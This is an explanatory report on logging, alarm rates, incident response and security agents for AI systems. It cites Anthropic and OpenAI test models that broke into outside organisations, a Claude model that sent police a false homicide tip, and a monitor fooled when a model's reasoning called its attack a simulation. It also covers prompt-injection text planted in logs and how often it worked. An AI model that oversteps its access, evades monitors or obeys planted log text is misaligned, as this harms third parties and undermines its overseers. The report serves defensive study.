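The payment service's own log can't explain why the wrong customer got $900. To find out which agent acted, for whom and on what instruction, the shop needs a fuller entry:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | Support agent, run 4127 | Which agent acted |
| Versions | Model, harness and policy versions | Whether the same set-up is still in use |
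| Principal | The support manager | For whom the agent acted |
| Instruction | "Refund the customers who complained this week" | What it was supposed to do |
| Material read | 40 emails and 14 orders | Whether planted text came first |
| Action | $900 refund, with the order and account numbers | What it did |
| Credential | Payment key for run 4127 | What access it used |
| Decision | Allowed by rule 3, with no human approval | Which safeguard let it through |
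| Result | Confirmed at 14:02:07 | Whether the action took effect |

An investigator can use this entry to check whether the emails contained planted instructions, whether the agent switched accounts to avoid a limit, and whether rule 3 was wrong. The run number should also go to the payment service, so the shop can match the two logs. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by time and amount, which is difficult when several agents are issuing refunds at once.

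A login shared by many runs, like the one OpenAI's agents used for the package service, can't show which run sent a request.

Matching records between companies can take even longer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across both that account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. These matches were the first good evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

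The shop should store its log where the agent can't edit or delete it, and restrict who can read it, because a record of everything the agent read will include customers' letters and addresses. Deleting entries quickly would protect customers but could destroy evidence. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, and by then a log that kept entries for only 90 days would have had nothing from the incident.

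### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten of those sessions involve serious overreach. The company's monitor detects 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones.

If ten of one million agent sessions are bad, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,009 alarms. About 1,000 of those will be false, so only about one alarm in 112 will be real.

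In general, with n sessions, b of them bad, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (n − b))

When bad sessions are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate:

| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detects every bad session | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
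| One-tenth the false alarm rate | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

The total number of alarms matters too. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. At the same rates, the shop, with perhaps 200 sessions a day, would get a false alarm about every five days, which the manager can easily check. But it would get only about two real alarms every three years, and the manager may well have stopped reading alarms carefully by the time a real one arrives.

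Monitors that judge each action separately produce more false alarms in long sessions. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per action and errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If each alarm ends the session, the agent will often fail to finish long tasks. A company can tolerate many more false alarms from an offline monitor, because they take up reviewers' time but don't interrupt anyone's work.

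### Adding a second review

A second, more careful review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alarms in the example and 1% of the false ones. About eight real alarms and ten false ones remain, so 45% are real, and a person can check them all in three hours. Because the second review also discards some real alarms, the company catches 81% of bad sessions instead of 90%.

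A second review works only if the second reviewer tends to make different mistakes from the first. If both reviewers are language models that read the same misleading text, the second may repeat the first one's error.

Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and scanned them in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read those transcripts in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

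People could not have done the second stage by hand. At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

Finding the four incidents again is a fairly weak test of the scan, because Anthropic already knew about them and could design the search accordingly. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage discarded would probably not show how many other incidents the scan missed. The known incidents came from only seven of the 481 million runs, so a sample of any practical size would probably contain no bad runs even if the scan had missed several.

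A search also misses anything in records it doesn't cover. In July, Anthropic searched only the runs it believed could have had internet access, so it missed the January break-in. It found the missing transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR's investigation.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings as false positives. Anthropic found that this had sometimes happened with a separate system that checks training tasks for flaws, and that flawed tasks stayed in training longer as a result. By spring 2026, the system was flagging problems faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

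### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins?

Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the three break-ins it had studied in depth. None of these monitors had been active during the tests.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers in released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 66% | Would have denied 7% |
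| Offline monitor | Would have caught it | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it |

Anthropic also tested the live monitors it built after the incidents and found that they reliably catch this behaviour. This result is the least surprising, since Anthropic designed the monitors for this purpose.

The cyber classifiers caught all three break-ins early, but they were reacting to the instructions, which openly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each record, including many from before the model got online. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would also have stopped the legitimate part of the exercise. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests.

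The auto-mode classifier did badly on the research model, possibly because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier's instructions told it to allow those. A denial also doesn't end the run. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic thinks the repeated denials would have stopped Mythos 5 or at least alerted a user.

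The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this description and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. If the 1% rate held across the run's nearly 1,900 actions, the monitor would have raised about 19 flags, few enough that a reviewer could easily mistake them for false alarms.

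The offline monitor caught the research model's break-in largely because the model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. The monitor did not flag the tool calls or their results, perhaps because they didn't make the harm obvious.

A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would probably have caught all three break-ins, but it would also produce more false alarms than either version alone.

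These results don't cover milder cases such as the false police tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October halt on live internet access will last until the company confirms its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### How long it took

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
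| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the improvised message board and getting online without permission |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare data portal |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the hacking test; the run continues |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to an administrator-level compromise of the package service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
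| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip to Philadelphia police |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacts the three organisations |
| August | Anthropic finds the January break-in |
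| September | The Australian government learns of the Medicare break-in |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the false tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and another nine to tell the police. According to The Hacker News, the case emerged from a review of transcripts that began in July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms the date Anthropic notified the police, which was two days before the company published its report.

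Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the June break-in until September, a delay of between two and four months. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before OpenAI found the break-in, so it is unclear whether the main problem was poor monitoring or slow notification.

Outsiders sometimes noticed trouble before the AI developers did. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package long before Anthropic discovered the incident, and Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems before OpenAI made the connection. But smaller organisations may not have such defences.

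### An alarm needs someone who can stop the agent

On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated a genuine alert and explained it largely correctly. According to OpenAI, they linked the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call response staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

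Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through a different flaw after OpenAI had rebuilt the package service. Pausing all the hacking tests until somebody understood the message board probably would have prevented it. But when OpenAI resumed the tests in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

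On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began to stop the test at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and access keys), took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Staff deleted that account just before 01:00 the next morning.

OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for notifying staff when its reasoning monitors find something concerning. The most serious alerts page the people on duty, who may end the experiment, at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

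If the same limits had applied to the 19 July alert, staff would have paused the test by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The rule also means that staff who are unsure now need a good reason to let a run continue. In June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

A company can't pause work for every alarm. At 1,009 alarms a day, nine of them real, it would constantly interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI therefore plans to rank alerts by severity and define a response for each level.

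If a shop's alert about unusual refunds goes at night to an outside technician who can't cancel the agent's payment key, the agent will keep issuing refunds until the manager wakes up. The technician needs both permission to cancel the key and a login that can do it. The shop could also have the payment service suspend the key automatically if nobody responds to the alert within ten minutes.

### Responding to an incident

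If the shop's agent has sent refunds to the wrong people, the shop should:

1. Cancel the agent's credentials and stop the run. If other agents share the payment key, they have to stop too.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the affected systems before repairing anything.
3. Work out everything the agent reached, and check other runs for the same behaviour.
4. Reverse what it can, and replace any credentials the agent may have read.
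5. Tell the people affected.
6. Restart the agent only after fixing the cause, with the approval of someone who has the authority to refuse.

Saving evidence can delay shutting down a compromised system, which may keep doing harm in the meantime. When OpenAI found the compromised package service on 5 July, it took the service offline and preserved its storage, which stopped the activity there without destroying the evidence.

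Finding every copy of an agent can also take longer than expected. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. A company that keeps a list of its agents, with the credentials and connectors each one uses, can find every copy much faster.

OpenAI's new response plan specifies which teams take part and who can decide to pause a system, isolate it, notify outsiders or restart it. It makes restarting a separate decision, which is sensible given that the tests resumed on 7 July before the people in charge had all the information.

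### Telling the people affected

Outside victims often depend on the operator to notify them because they have no other sign that anything happened. A useful notice includes when the agent acted, the systems and accounts it reached, any data it took, and technical details the victim can search for in its own logs. Anthropic gave PyPI's team such details about the malicious package.

Early notices to victims are usually incomplete and sometimes wrong. Anthropic wrote to the three victims three days after it found the break-ins, and later had to revise its account of why they happened. Early notice is still better for victims, because they can replace stolen credentials without waiting for a full explanation of the model's behaviour.

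Anthropic notified each government agency affected by its October cases and briefed the White House. It did not publish the affected organisations' names, partly because doing so could expose flaws in their systems.

The law does little about slow detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but such duties begin only when the company knows about them. A company that doesn't look through its records may have nothing to report. OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Depending on its wording, this requirement might not cover the false police tip, because Haiku 4.5 only filled in a public form.

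Outsiders also have trouble finding out how often agents exceed their limits. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in September that its reply to his questions about the July incidents was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. A week later, Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident. It has not released the others, which it had earlier said it was withholding to protect the organisations involved.

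## What changes when the security product is itself an agent?

A security agent is an AI agent that does defensive work, such as investigating alerts, isolating machines, revoking credentials or installing patches. It can respond to an alarm on its own within seconds, even at 3 a.m. when the manager is asleep, but it needs more access than almost any other agent a company runs.

### From alert to action

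Incident response means containing an attack, limiting the damage and recovering. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes it as still largely manual and therefore slow. Much of the work is reading logs, which language models do well.

Suppose a security agent receives an alert that a computer in the shop's office has sent a large file to an unfamiliar address. The agent can use its connectors to look up which program sent the file, who was logged in and whether other computers have contacted the same address. The transfer might be theft or the nightly backup to a new provider. If it looks like theft, the agent can propose isolating the computer from the network or do so itself.

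Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built a system that separates the investigation from the action:

1. A sensor raises an alert, and ordinary software starts the agent meant for that kind of alert.
2. The agent receives a file of local facts, such as which servers handle monitoring. It can run a limited number of searches in the logs but can't change anything.
3. It writes a report in a fixed format, with the target, the evidence and a yes or no on whether this is an attack.
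4. Ordinary software checks the format and whether the requested action is on a fixed list.
5. If the report passes and confirms an attack, the software blocks the connection.

In one run, a web server was sending both harmless monitoring data and the attacker's traffic to the same address. The agent told them apart by the program and the port (the numbered channel a program uses), and the system blocked only the attacker's connection. A rule that blocked the address would have stopped the monitoring data too.

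Security agents also work before an attack. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a page about its cyber defence programme, describes a continuous loop in which agents list a company's systems, find and confirm weaknesses, assign them to someone, fix them and prove that the fixes work.

### The case for acting without waiting

In December 2026 the AI company Perplexity disclosed that an autonomous attacker had spent about two weeks trying to steal credentials from its systems. The aim was to use other companies' AI models through Amazon's cloud at someone else's expense. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the attacker sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on 2 November. It spread its activity over more than 40 accounts, so the full volume wasn't visible from any one of them.

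The attacker also worked for long periods without a person. Markovic reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) that one of the attacker's agents created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours, about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 at once. If a defender needs 20 minutes to wake up, read an alert and approve a response, such an attacker will have created about five more tasks by then.

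The attacker got much further at two other companies. At one, it found a customer's access token that someone had deleted from the company's code but never revoked, and used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. A security agent with permission to revoke exposed tokens could have revoked this one before the attacker used it. Revoking a token takes seconds, and if the agent revokes one by mistake, someone usually only has to issue a new one.

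Perplexity's own defence is weaker evidence for autonomous action. Its agent platform, Perplexity Computer, flagged the probing and alerted the security team. But fixed checks on web addresses and permissions blocked every attempt, and would have done so even if the agent had missed the attack. The account also comes from Perplexity, which sells the platform.

### How security agents do in tests

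Barbieri and colleagues tested their agents on an emulated company network against an attack modelled on a real ransomware group. In 13 of 18 trials, the system contained the attack on the first machine and no files left the network. It blocked the attack 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

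Four of the five failures came from the format. The model analysed the activity but didn't finish with a report that the software could read. In the fifth, it wrote a valid report that failed to confirm the attack. The choice of model made a large difference:

| Model | Attacks contained | Average time to block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 33 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 58 seconds |
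| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 6 | 50 seconds |

All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what a current agent can do. But six successes in six trials are weak evidence. Even if the trials were independent, an agent that succeeds only 61% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row. These trials repeated the same attack, so they are less informative than independent ones.

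The more serious gap is that every trial contained an attack, so an agent that blocked anything unusual would have scored 18 out of 18. Barbieri and colleagues therefore can't estimate how often their agents would block legitimate traffic, and they propose testing with ordinary traffic next.

Another 18 planned runs, using three more models, did not take place because the companies hosting those models rejected the requests. Two of the model names no longer worked, and the third model didn't accept one of the settings. A company whose security agent relies on an outside model could discover a problem like this during an attack.

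Other results point in the same direction but come from simulations and prototypes. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), one language-model defender matched the best entry in CAGE-2, a simulated network for comparing automated defenders. That entry had learned by trial and error in such simulations, while the language model needed no retraining. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a prototype that takes about six seconds to respond to an incident, 60% of it spent writing up what happened. At that speed, a faster model would add very little to the time an agent saves over a person, and the harder question is whether the agent's decision is right.

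### Broad rights and logs that attackers can write

A security agent needs administrator rights across much of the company to isolate any machine or revoke any login. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets those rights too. Least privilege is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which machine an attacker will reach.

The agent also has to read text written by attackers. When someone visits the shop's website, the server logs the page they request, the name their browser gives and any username they try. The visitor chooses all three, so an attacker can include a prompt injection in the same request as the attack, and the shop's own logs will deliver it to the agent.

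Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. They gave GPT-4o-mini artificial logs and asked it to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test had planted text in 120 malicious entries. The planted text succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, left the attack out of its summary or advised doing nothing. The table shows the kind of planted text that worked best on each task when the model had no defences.

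| Task | Planted text | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with only fixed answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | False claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise | Imitation of the system's own formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | Imitation of the system's own formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

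Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never got GPT-4o-mini to classify an attack as harmless. Newer models probably resist subtler attacks better than GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. But the model could only write text in this study, and Pandey and Bhujang expect agents that can search logs and act on them to be more exposed.

The result for summaries matters most for products that leave the decision to a person. With no defence, the model left the attack out of the summary or played it down, and almost never explicitly called it harmless. A manager who read only the summary would have had nothing to question.

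One remedy is to keep most of the log away from the model. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), the model gets a few sample lines and writes a search program, which then runs over the whole log without network access. A planted line in the sample could still spoil the search, but the program couldn't send the results to an outsider. The paper suggests that when the logs are critical, a person review the program before it runs.

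Pandey and Bhujang also recommend letting a model advise doing nothing only when software can check the evidence for that advice. This makes it harder for an attacker to silence an alarm, but an attacker may instead want to trigger a false one. Someone who can't break into the shop's order server could plant signs of an attack there so that the security agent disconnects it. The fixed list of actions in PocketAgents limits the damage but doesn't prevent this, because the list may allow disconnecting a server.

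### What one mistake can stop

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Falcon runs partly in the core of the operating system so it can detect and stop attacks early, and an error there crashes the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

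CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could no longer start properly, so technicians had to fix them one at a time. A bug in the company's checking software had let the faulty file through, and CrowdStrike then released it widely instead of to a small group first. The company has since committed to releasing such updates in stages.

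The outage involved no attacker or AI agent, but it shows how much damage privileged security software can do by mistake. A security agent has similar power over the machines it protects. It judges each case separately, but customers of the same product may all have the same model with the same instructions. If an update to a popular program resembles malware, their agents could all isolate healthy machines in the same hour.

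### When automatic isolation pays

Whether an agent should isolate a machine without asking depends on the chance that the attack is real and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose waiting for a person costs $150,000 if the attack is real, and isolating a healthy machine costs $5,000 in lost work. Let p be the chance of a real attack. Then

expected cost of waiting = p × $150,000

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × $5,000

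Isolating a machine that really is under attack adds no cost here, because a person would have isolated it anyway. Acting is cheaper when

p > 5,000 / (150,000 + 5,000) ≈ 3.2%

So the agent should isolate the machine even if the alarm is probably false. But if the machine runs a hospital system and a needless isolation costs $1 million, the agent should isolate it only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,150,000, or about 87%.

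| Chance of a real attack | Expected cost of waiting | Of isolating an ordinary machine | Of isolating the hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | $1,350 | $4,955 | $991,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $4,500 | $900,000 |
| 45% | $67,500 | $2,750 | $550,000 |
| 90% | $135,000 | $500 | $100,000 |

The first and third rows use the share of alarms that were real in the earlier monitoring example, before and after a second review. Without that review, isolating a machine after every alarm would lose money even if each isolation cost only $5,000. After the review, automatic isolation would save money on ordinary machines but not on the hospital system.

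The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If isolation prevents only half of the $150,000 loss, perhaps because the attacker has already copied some files, the threshold for an ordinary machine rises to about 6%. A real attack on a hospital could also cost far more than $150,000. If waiting would cost $5 million, the hospital's threshold falls from 87% to about 17%. Patients would also bear some of the harm from either choice, and a dollar figure measures that harm poorly.

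A less drastic action can help more than a better estimate. If the hospital can prevent the loss by blocking one suspicious connection for $20,000, the threshold at the original $150,000 is about 12%.

The least certain number is p. A model's statement that it is 90% sure is useful only if about nine in ten such cases turn out to be attacks, which a company can check against its own past alarms. Planted text can also push the model's estimate up or down, so the estimate may be least accurate when someone is trying to mislead the agent.

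### Grades of autonomy

Companies don't have to choose between an agent that acts freely and one that only writes reports. They can set a different grade for each kind of action:

| Grade | What the agent does | Where it might suit the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Investigates and suggests a response | Rebuilding the order database | A misleading summary can mislead the manager |
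| Act after approval | Prepares the action and waits for a yes | Patching the server that takes payments | Nobody may be awake to approve it |
| Act and report | Acts at once and tells someone | Isolating an office laptop, revoking an exposed token | A mistake takes effect before anyone checks |

SENTINEL-RL divides actions mainly by whether the company can undo them. The agent may take reversible steps after a second agent, the critic, has checked the evidence, but an irreversible change to the network always needs a person. *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks possible responses by their effect on the business and asks for human approval of high-risk ones. Reversibility alone isn't enough. In the hospital example, staff can reconnect an isolated machine in a minute, but being without it until then may be very harmful.

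According to SENTINEL-RL, security chiefs tend to raise five concerns before they authorise an autonomous agent. Only the first, the consequences of false alarms, is about the agent's accuracy. The others are whether they can reverse its actions, whether they can test a response safely first, whether its records will satisfy auditors, and when a person has to step in.

Barbieri and colleagues list time-limited blocks and approval by several people among the controls their system still lacks. A time limit would suit the shop well. The agent could isolate a laptop at 3 a.m. for four hours, and the isolation would then end unless the manager extended it. A real attacker might wait out the four hours, however. The shop could also let the agent isolate at most three machines a night without approval. That cap would do little against a large attack, but it would keep one misjudgement from shutting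 down the whole business.

Patches usually need more caution than isolation, because a bad patch can break the service it was meant to protect. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that with Anthropic's tools, qualified people must still approve code changes before anyone applies them.

### Conditions on the most capable models

The models that are best at defence are also good at attack, so OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use them for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out the following levels of access.

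| Access | Intended work | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Defence, such as incident response and checking patches | Identity checks, monitoring and a legal declaration; hardware security keys for individual accounts |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Authorised research and testing with specialised cyber models | The same, for more specialised and closely governed work |
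| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Identity checks; access keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations only, up to 75 users; background checks and limits on outgoing connections |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; in-depth review with the US government |

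From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived access keys. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse (for 30 days with its Mythos models), according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Compliance differs greatly between the levels. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, many of them for attack techniques, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95% under Daybreak Red, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2% under Daybreak Blue. Shao reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) that OpenAI released its successor model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026, at first only to a small number of approved customers.

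Most of these conditions are meant to keep criminals from using the models, and they do less to stop an approved customer's agent from going too far. Daybreak Blue removes the guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic also loosens its safeguards for approved users. Both companies had said that such safeguards would have stopped the break-ins their models carried out in tests. A security agent may therefore have the broadest permissions in the company and fewer safeguards than the agent that answers customers' emails.

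OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It strongly encourages customers who use its Codex agent to have software review risky actions before they run, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI also advises customers to define which systems an agent may touch, and to run security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. An agent that looks for flaws in a copy of some code can work away from production systems, but an agent that isolates live machines can't, because it has to act on those systems.

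Many companies will get these models through a security firm. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says access to the model stays with the approved partner, which agrees the limits of the work with the customer and reviews findings before anyone acts on them. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. These restrictions make the model harder to misuse, but a shop whose order server goes offline depends on the security firm's records to find out why.

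## How do connected agents shape competition among security products?

When the shop's AI agent issues a refund, it runs on a computer, connects over a network, uses a login and sends a tool call to the payment service. Security companies sell products that find, limit or watch a customer's agents at each of these points. Few products cover the whole path, so the companies are buying one another. The AI laboratories have also begun to sell their own security products.

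### Where the products sit

| Position | What a product there can see | What it can block | What it can miss | Some sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Programs, files and users on a computer | A running program | Agents on other companies' servers | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne |
| Network | Which services an agent contacts | A connection | Actions on the device; traffic between two outside services | Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks |
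| Login | Which accounts and tokens an agent uses | A sign-in or a token | What the agent does with a valid token | Okta, CyberArk |
| Connector gateway | Tool names and arguments | A single tool call | Calls that go around the gateway | CrowdStrike |
| Model | Prompts and answers, sometimes reasoning | A prompt or an answer | What a program does once it runs | Fiddler AI, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Testing before release | Weaknesses under simulated attack | A release | Anything that changes after the test | Dreadnode, Cisco, Tenable |

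When the agent sends the $900 refund, a product on the device detects that the agent's program has contacted the payment service, which it does all day. A network product records a connection to a permitted service, and a login product finds a valid key. Only a product at the gateway or at the model receives the amount, unless the network product reads the contents of the request. But if the agent writes a program that contacts the payment service directly, the call never reaches the gateway, and the network product has the better chance of catching it.

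Even the leading device products have limited insight into what happens inside a web browser unless the customer installs an extra component there, according to Forrester's *CrowdStrike’s Planned Acquisition Of Seraphic Highlights The Need To Address Endpoint Risks*. This gap matters for agents that work mainly by operating a browser. In January 2026, CrowdStrike announced plans to buy Seraphic, a browser security company.

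Sellers have begun to group several of these positions under the name "AI detection and response". *AI detection and response emerges as a security category* (Villamil, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, includes the gateway, the prompts, the model and the harness in the category. CrowdStrike got its first technology of this kind by acquiring a company called Pangea. In September 2026 it released Falcon Guardian, which extends its device software to agents as they run.

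Testing before release is a different kind of product, because it can't stop a live agent. Cisco and Tenable use OpenAI's models to inspect MCP servers before customers trust them, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a page about its security partners. Like the manager's review of the parcel tracker, these inspections don't cover later changes.

### Why CrowdStrike wants Zscaler

On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike, best known for protecting devices, agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares. Eddy and Walker (2026), in *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market*, call it the biggest cybersecurity acquisition on record, ahead of Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz. CrowdStrike and Zscaler expect to complete their deal between August 2027 and January 2028, so customers will deal with two suppliers for at least eight more months.

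The chief executives of CrowdStrike and Zscaler both gave AI agents as the reason for making their acquisition deal now. *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports an example from CrowdStrike's George Kurtz, in which an agent takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an AI model the company hasn't approved. CrowdStrike's software would detect the activity on the laptop, and Zscaler's would track where the data went. Kurtz promises "one detection, one decision, and one kill switch" across both products.

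Alarms can be more useful when they combine records from devices and the network. Suppose agents on the shop's laptops open the customer file 200 times a day and contact unfamiliar web addresses 300 times a day. The manager couldn't check 500 alarms a day. But if the same agent does both within a minute only twice a day, the manager can check those two cases. Somebody still has to match the two sets of records quickly enough for the manager to act.

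The two companies may not need to merge for that. They already had more than 2,000 shared customers and 16 product integrations, according to *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization* (Kerravala, 2026). In September, *Zscaler and CrowdStrike Expand Strategic Partnership with Integrations to Unify Cross-Domain Security* (Coffman and Bennett, 2026) announced further work to automate responses across both companies' products, which is much of what Kurtz now promises from the merger.

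Kerravala, an industry analyst, takes the merger as evidence that partnerships fall short. If integrations between separate products could work anywhere, they should have worked for these two companies. Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, said there was "only so much you can do" as partners. A single company can combine its data and write one policy for both products, and it doesn't depend on a partner that might lose interest.

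The merger is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the companies had other reasons to combine. Each can now sell its products to the other's customers, and together they compete better with Palo Alto Networks. Rumours of a deal had also circulated for some time before agents became the explanation.

Even a perfect merger would leave part of the path uncovered. If the shop rents its support agent from a software company, the agent may run on that company's servers and contact the payment service from there. It then uses neither the shop's laptops nor its network, so the shop needs a control at the login, the gateway or the payment service.

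### Smaller purchases and the AI Kill Switch

Three weeks earlier CrowdStrike had announced two purchases that deal directly with agents. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, describes what the two companies do:

- **Fiddler AI** lets developers compare models and settings to find the combination with the least risk, and trace a bad result back to the step that went wrong. Once an agent is in use, Fiddler's own models filter its prompts and output.
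- **Dreadnode** launches simulated attacks on agents with over 100 methods. It also checks the MCP servers they depend on and ranks the flaws by severity.

The reported price of both is about 1% of what CrowdStrike is paying for Zscaler. So although the companies talk a lot about agents, most of the money in this round of deals is going toward an established network business.

CrowdStrike will base a product called Falcon Observe on Fiddler's technology. Kurtz compared it to a flight recorder that explains every action and decision (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). Investigators badly need a record of agents' actions, and making one is feasible, but explaining decisions is much harder. Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of its own incidents, even though it had far more access to the model than a security company will have.

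The AI Kill Switch, which CrowdStrike added to Falcon Guardian at the same time, lets an administrator shut down one agent or all of them, cut off their network access and prevent them from starting again. CrowdStrike calls this a first step towards stopping agents across logins, cloud services and browsers as well, so the switch may not cover those yet.

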